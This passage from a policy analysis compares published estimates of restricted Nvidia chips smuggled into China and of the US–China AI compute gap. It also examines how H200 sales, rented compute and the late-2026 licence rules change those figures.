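The estimates are fairly close in number of chips but differ more in compute, because Epoch AI assumes that smugglers moved newer models, with Blackwells making up about half the chips smuggled in 2025. The similar chip counts are weaker evidence than three independent estimates would be, since all three use the CNAS work. The diversion cases are the main new evidence.

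Epoch AI's yearly smuggling figures equal about 4.5 percent of the Institute for Progress's total for American production in 2024 and 3.5 percent in 2025, close to the assumed 4 percent. The two groups measure Blackwells slightly differently, but on these numbers smuggling roughly kept pace with production from 2024 to 2025.

### New evidence in late 2026

In November 2026, *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) gave a larger figure of more than 1.5 gigawatts for the restricted Nvidia chips that had ended up in China, excluding chips that Nvidia designed to comply with the export rules. The figure comes from SemiAnalysis's commercial model of where AI chips go, so outsiders cannot easily check it.

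Newer chips do more computing per watt, so how much compute 1.5 gigawatts can power depends on the mix of chips. Ignoring cooling, it could be 1.2 million H100-equivalents if the chips were all H200s, or as many as 3 million by TPP if they were all B300s. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converted the 1.5 gigawatts into "up to 1.5 million" chips. That implies one kilowatt per chip, which is less than an H200 or B300 uses when its share of the server's power is included.

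The lower figure could be consistent with Epoch AI's estimate. If smuggling continued through 2026 at the rate Epoch AI estimated for 2025, the running total would have passed 1 million by November.

In December, Nanos and colleagues supported the SemiAnalysis figure with public trade statistics. China reports importing servers from Taiwan worth 75 times what Taiwan reports sending. Much of the mismatch arises because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it ships them, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia appears only in China's figures. The category also includes ordinary servers, which are legal to sell. But servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 on average, which is typical of AI servers. SemiAnalysis estimates the value visible in public data at about $11 billion or more in 2026.

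At $400,000 for an eight-chip server, $11 billion would buy 220,000 chips. If they were H200s, they would equal 58,000 B300s. The Institute for Progress estimates that a B300 server costs $530,000, and at that price the same money would buy about 166,000 B300s. Both figures are well below the 276,000 that the Institute assumed for 2026, though public trade data probably miss many shipments.

Investigators have not published a figure for how many Nvidia chips, if any, Megaspeed smuggled into China. The Department of Justice (2026) gave an update on its investigation on 17 November. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) describes the case as criminal. ChinaTechNews' *Bessent vs Lutnick* (2026) reports that the company bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips and denies smuggling. A ChinaTechNews commentary, *The China syndrome threatens America’s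 AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), links it to at least $7.5 billion of shipments. Neither amount measures smuggling, because Megaspeed also rented chips abroad to Chinese customers. Grunewald's *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026) estimates that smuggled and rented chips together made up almost half of China's AI compute.

Nvidia's testimony did little to narrow the range. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told two House committees on 1 December that he believed the company had complied with all export laws and that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. A Democratic congressman quoted in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) said that by the end of the interview Huang had accepted that some Nvidia chips had reached China. The committee's Republicans said Huang could not recall or did not know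 how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed.

Two days later, Huang told the Senate only that he "did not believe" Megaspeed was diverting chips (Huang 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). Hanson (2026), in *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony*, noted that this statement would remain true even if investigators found that Megaspeed had diverted chips. Nvidia could also have obeyed the law while later buyers smuggled its chips, so its claim of compliance is consistent with either a small or a large number of smuggled chips.

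Past smuggling may not predict future smuggling because of the licence rules of November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) cites an "unacceptable risk of diversion" as the reason for requiring licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Shipments to American companies there are exempt only if the exporter reports them. Nvidia reportedly told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. That could cut smuggling well below 4 percent of US output. But Nanos and colleagues believe that re-exports from the United States are the largest source of China's restricted chips, and licences for those five countries would not stop chips that reach China from the United States by other routes.

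## How large the gap is, and what legal chip sales do to it

Published estimates of the American lead in AI compute range from 5:1 to 49:1. They differ mostly because the low estimates compare each country's total compute, while the high ones compare what each would add in a single year if no American chips reached China.

### Installed compute

In a RAND commentary, Heim puts the US share of AI compute in spring 2025 at 77 percent and China's at 12 percent, a ratio of 6.4 to 1. He also says the US has roughly 10 times China's capacity, but doesn't explain why the two figures differ. In October 2025, the Institute for Progress cited a fivefold US lead, but for AI supercomputers rather than all chips.

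Aqib Zakaria made a fuller count of China's side for ChinaTalk in 2026, adding up every way Chinese companies get compute.

| Source of compute | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips from Chinese designers | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Legal purchases of foreign chips | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chips rented in other countries | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |

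China's total, including rented chips, is 2.8 million, with a range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. Zakaria compares it with Epoch AI's estimate of 20 million for the whole world. If three-quarters of that is in the United States, as the Institute for Progress believes, the US has 15 million. That is about eight times the 1.8 million inside China, or five times the total including rented chips. Heim's ratio of 6.4 falls between the two.

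Nick Corvino, in a companion article for ChinaTalk that rounds Zakaria's total to 2.7 million, estimated how much compute Chinese AI services and labs need. He also arrived at 2.8 million. He started from workloads that would keep 237,000 H100-equivalents busy around the clock, allowed for idle time, and added a pool of chips for training. He then divided by 20 percent, his guess at the share of China's whole fleet in use at any moment:

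237,000 ÷ 0.55 + 128,000 = 559,000

559,000 ÷ 0.2 = 2.8 million

The agreement is weak evidence, because a guess of 10 percent would have given 5.6 million and one of 30 percent would have given 1.9 million. The method also seems to count idle inference chips twice, once in each division. Dividing only the busy chips by 20 percent gives 1.8 million at most.

### What the gap limits

Chinese models have come close to American ones despite the controls, but the controls may still be holding China back. In April 2025, Heim predicted that China would probably match American models that year, and he argued that a shortage of total compute would hurt China in other ways. He compared compute to factory equipment. A company with few production lines can still make one flagship product, but it can't make many copies or try out many new designs. China can give one important training run all the chips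 it needs, but it can't support as many leading AI companies as the US, run as many experiments at once or serve as many users.

DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, which do arithmetic as fast as H100s. About 2,000 of these chips could do that in two months, and China has the equivalent of 1.8 million. Corvino suspects that Chinese labs understate their compute, but even several times as many chips would be a tiny share of China's total.

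Heim's argument explains how Chinese and US models can converge in quality while the compute gap stays wide. It also means that model quality is a poor test of whether the export controls work, and that critics and supporters should look at deployment instead. The evidence on deployment comes mostly from Chinese companies' own statements. According to CFR, DeepSeek has repeatedly named access to compute as its biggest constraint, most recently in December 2025.

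Heim thought the controls might eventually hurt training too, if training clusters keep growing. He estimated that matching 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s might take 300,000 Ascend 910Cs, which would use more power and be harder to coordinate.

### One year's new chips

The Institute for Progress's ratio of 31 to 1 covers chips made in 2026. It assumes that American buyers get three-quarters of a forecast US output of 6.89 million B300-equivalents. For China, it averages two forecasts of Huawei's output and adds half as much again for other Chinese designers:

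6.89 million × 0.75 = 5.17 million

(62,000 + 160,000) ÷ 2 × 1.5 = 167,000

5.17 million ÷ 167,000 = 31

Epoch AI later published higher 2026 estimates for both Nvidia and Huawei. Neither group has put those estimates through the Institute's method, but the calculation is short. In H100-equivalents, with Nvidia at 63 percent of US output:

23 million ÷ 0.63 × 0.75 = 27.4 million

880,000 × 1.5 = 1.32 million

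27.4 million ÷ 1.32 million = 21

On these numbers, the gap is a third narrower than the Institute expected, because Huawei obtained more memory than the earlier forecasts assumed. But the allowance for other Chinese designers may be too generous. In Zakaria's count, they have supplied only 29 percent as much compute as Huawei. Using that share would put the ratio at 24 to 1.

CFR compared Huawei with Nvidia alone. Under its aggressive assumptions, Huawei produces 5 percent as much compute as Nvidia in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Epoch AI's estimates also put the 2026 share at just under 4 percent, but the two agree partly by chance, because CFR used higher figures for both companies. CFR assumed 2 million Huawei chips, while Epoch AI estimates 1.5 million. CFR also equated 3 million H200s with about 9 percent of Nvidia's 2026 compute, which implies a total of about 33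 million H100-equivalents, compared with Epoch AI's 23 million.

### The nine B30A scenarios

The Institute calculated the 31 to 1 ratio to show what the US would lose by selling China the B30A. This proposed Nvidia chip had half the B300's dies, memory and speed, and cost about half as much. Chinese labs could have matched an American cluster for about 20 percent more by buying twice as many chips.

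The nine scenarios vary how many American chips reach China and whether manufacturers can make extra chips to replace them. If they can, supply is elastic and American buyers lose no chips; otherwise, each chip sent to China leaves one fewer for everyone else.

| What reaches China in 2026 | US lead, elastic supply | US lead, inelastic supply |
|---|---|---|
| No American chips | 31 | 31 |
| 4 percent of US output, smuggled | 11.7 | 11.2 |
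| 26 percent of Nvidia's output | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| 45 percent of Nvidia's output | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 45 percent of all US output | 1.6 | China leads by 1.1 |

The 26 percent is China's share of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls. In that scenario China buys 1.13 million B300-equivalents and makes 167,000, for a total of 1.3 million:

5.17 million ÷ 1.3 million = 4.0

(6.89 million − 1.13 million) × 0.75 ÷ 1.3 million = 3.3

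The 45 percent figure assumes stockpiling like that of 2024, when several makers of chipmaking equipment earned well over 40 percent of their revenue in China. The last row also assumes that Google and Amazon would sell their chips to Chinese customers or build large data centres in China, though they normally only rent their chips out. The Institute describes the elastic version of that row as China buying 31 percent of planned output, but its ratio of 1.6 requires 45 percent. The 31 percent is China's resulting share of revenue.

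Smuggling causes the largest drop in the table. At the assumed rate of 4 percent, China gets 276,000 B300-equivalents from smugglers, more than its own chipmakers produce, and the American lead falls from 31x to about 12x. The Institute's summary compares the 31x lead under a perfectly enforced ban with a lead of less than 4x under legal sales. If the ban is instead assumed to allow 4 percent smuggling, B30A sales would have cut the lead from about 12x to 4x. With Epoch AI's output figures and the same smuggling rate, the lead under the ban is about 10x.

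### The H200 decision

President Trump declined to allow B30A sales in November 2025 but approved sales of the older H200 in December. The Institute for Progress had just published a second set of scenarios for the H200. They assume that Chinese buyers spend about as much as before but get less for it, because an H200 cluster provides 70 percent as much training compute per dollar as a B300 cluster. They also assume that smugglers continue to bring in Blackwells.

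Without sales or smuggling, this analysis gives a US lead of 21x to 49x, depending on whether companies use Blackwell's 4-bit arithmetic. Its figures for unrestricted H200 sales are inconsistent. The summary gives a lead of 6.7x to 1.2x, while the main text gives 4.0x to 1.3x, or 6.7x to 2.1x if American companies make full use of 4-bit arithmetic. The summary apparently merges the two ranges, but that doesn't explain its 1.2x. The main text also says the 4.0x to 1.3x range assumes 4-bit use at scale, which must be a mistake because the next sentence presents 4-bit use as the alternative.

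Sales were not unrestricted in the end. The rule that the Commerce Department issued in January 2026 limits exports of a chip to half the volume shipped to customers for use in the United States. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates the limit from past sales of about 2.1 million H200s, three-quarters of them in the US:

2.1 million × 0.75 × 0.5 = 787,500

A similar AMD chip adds about 30,000, and IFP allows for up to one million in total in case the sales data are incomplete.

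IFP says one million H200s would give China about four times the compute it could make itself in 2026. That multiple is too high by IFP's earlier numbers. One million H200s equal about 264,000 B300-equivalents, which is four times the lowest forecast for Huawei but only 1.6 times the 167,000 B300-equivalents used to calculate the 31 to 1 ratio. One million H200s also provide less compute than the 1.32 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI's figures imply for all Chinese designers.

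Exporters must also certify that sales to China will not delay American orders or use factory capacity that would otherwise serve American customers. IFP found only weak evidence that selling existing stock would do so, since few customers were still buying Hopper chips. New production was different, because memory, advanced wafers and packaging were all scarce. An H200 uses six stacks of memory and a B200 uses eight of the same type, so each new H200 could cost three-quarters of a B200. At 8 bits:

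0.75 × 4,500 ÷ 1,979 = 1.7

The US would therefore lose at most 1.7 times as much compute as China gained, and only if memory makers couldn't expand supply at all. Even then, China's gain would change the ratio much more than America's loss. On Epoch AI's output figures, one million H200s would cut the American lead from 21 times to about 12 times. If all of them displaced B200s, the lead would fall only a little further, to about 11 times.

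### What China bought in 2026

Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by January. Nvidia had 700,000 in stock and made another 250,000 by early March, then paused production while it waited for Beijing to approve imports. It announced a restart later that month. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports that Nvidia had begun shipping small batches by the time of its second-quarter results, but these made up less than 1 percent of its data-centre revenue. Even if that revenue were $100 billion a quarter, 1 percent would be only about 37,000 chips at the reported price of $27,000 each.

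The market research firm IDC nevertheless counted 678,000 Nvidia accelerators shipped in China in the first half of 2026, or 34 percent of the market, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026), which cites Reuters. Huawei shipped 572,000. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) notes that IDC did not say which Nvidia products it had counted or whether they included the B200 and B300.

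Nvidia's shipments fell 44 percent from the previous year, so IDC must have counted about 1.2 million in the first half of 2025. The Institute for Progress used Nvidia's revenue to estimate only 460,000 H20s for roughly that period, and Epoch AI estimates that 280,000 chips were smuggled in all of 2025. IDC's count therefore probably includes weaker Nvidia cards that the compute estimates leave out.

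This makes its unit counts a poor guide to compute. If all 678,000 Nvidia chips were H20s, they would equal about 100,000 H100s, well below the 290,000 to 430,000 for Huawei's shipments. If they were all H200s, Nvidia would be far ahead. Heim's 2025 comparison of 200,000 Ascends with 700,000 to 1 million H20s has the same weakness. There are far more H20s, but by TPP they equal 105,000 to 150,000 H100s, while the Ascends, if all were 910Cs, equal about 150,000.

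IDC's Huawei count is more useful, because it supports Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. Huawei shipped 572,000 by June, which is 38 percent of that estimate. In the first half of 2025, it shipped a little over 300,000, also about 38 percent of Epoch AI's total for the year.

Eric Xu, a head of Huawei, said in September, citing Huawei's own data, that Ascends were outselling Nvidia's chips in China, but he admitted that Nvidia's share was hard to measure. He could be right despite IDC's count if he left out the weaker cards and smuggled chips, or if Huawei overtook Nvidia after June. In *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026), Jensen Huang says Nvidia has lost a market in which it once held a share of about 95 percent. He may also have had only Nvidia's advanced chips in mind. Li (2026) similarly distinguishes between sales and use in *China's AI chip share tops 50%,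 but Nvidia still rules frontier training*.

Grunewald's forecast for 2026 also relied on the H200 sales that have stalled. He expected China to acquire 320,000 B300-equivalents, with a range of 150,000 to 600,000. About 60 percent would be legal H200s and 25 percent Huawei chips. That implies about 730,000 H200s, far more than Nvidia appears to have delivered, and 80,000 B300-equivalents from Huawei, about a third of Epoch AI's estimate. His overestimate of H200s and underestimate of Huawei chips partly cancel, so his total may still be close.

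### Chips rented abroad

Grunewald left out chips that Chinese companies rent, because the companies don't own them. The Institute's scenarios also leave out rented compute. Grunewald noted, however, that a cluster Oracle was building for ByteDance in Southeast Asia might reach 250,000 B300-equivalents by the summer. If all the chips in that cluster were new and counted as Chinese, the 31 to 1 ratio would fall to about 12 to 1, almost as low as it would be with the assumed smuggling.

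Rented chips are the largest and least certain item in Zakaria's count. He counted chips in known projects by ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, then multiplied the total to allow for undiscovered projects. He doubts that Chinese labs can use these chips for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. That seems too pessimistic, since a lab can run an entire job inside one foreign data centre.

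When CFR wrote in December 2025, US controls allowed this kind of renting. The November 2026 rule requires licences for significant amounts of it. If Washington refused every licence and the rule worked perfectly, Chinese companies would lose about 36 percent of the compute Zakaria counts, and the US lead in installed compute would rise from about fivefold to eightfold.

### Whether sales slow Huawei

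The Institute for Progress argues that selling American chips adds to China's compute without reducing Huawei's output. Huawei can't make enough chips to meet Chinese demand, so it will sell all of them anyway. If demand did weaken, Beijing could order companies to buy Chinese.

Both parts of this argument have proved correct. Xu said Huawei lacked the capacity to meet demand even within China, and Beijing was already encouraging companies to use domestic chips by the time Washington approved the H200. But H200 sales stayed small after the approval, so export permission added much less to Chinese supply than the Institute and CFR had feared. The Institute had thought Chinese restrictions on Nvidia chips would probably be short-lived, and CFR had called the refusal of the H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic". Both underestimated how much compute Beijing would give up to support its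 own chipmakers.

The stronger argument for sales is that Chinese developers who can buy Nvidia chips have less reason to learn Huawei's software tools, report their faults and write code for them. The Institute concedes that a complete ban could push expert users such as DeepSeek towards Huawei's Ascend chips, but argues that Beijing is already pushing them that way and that better software is of little use without more chips. ServerNews reports that DeepSeek has since worked with Huawei's chips for more than a year and released tools that make them easier for other developers to use. Huawei's chip-design arm says leading labs depend less on Nvidia's software than they did two years ago, though it has an interest in saying so.

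It is hard to know whether earlier H200 sales would have prevented this, given Beijing's pressure to switch. The Institute's argument about output depends on the memory shortage, which Epoch AI expects to ease by 2028. If Huawei could then make more chips than its customers wanted, competition from Nvidia might begin to reduce Huawei's production.
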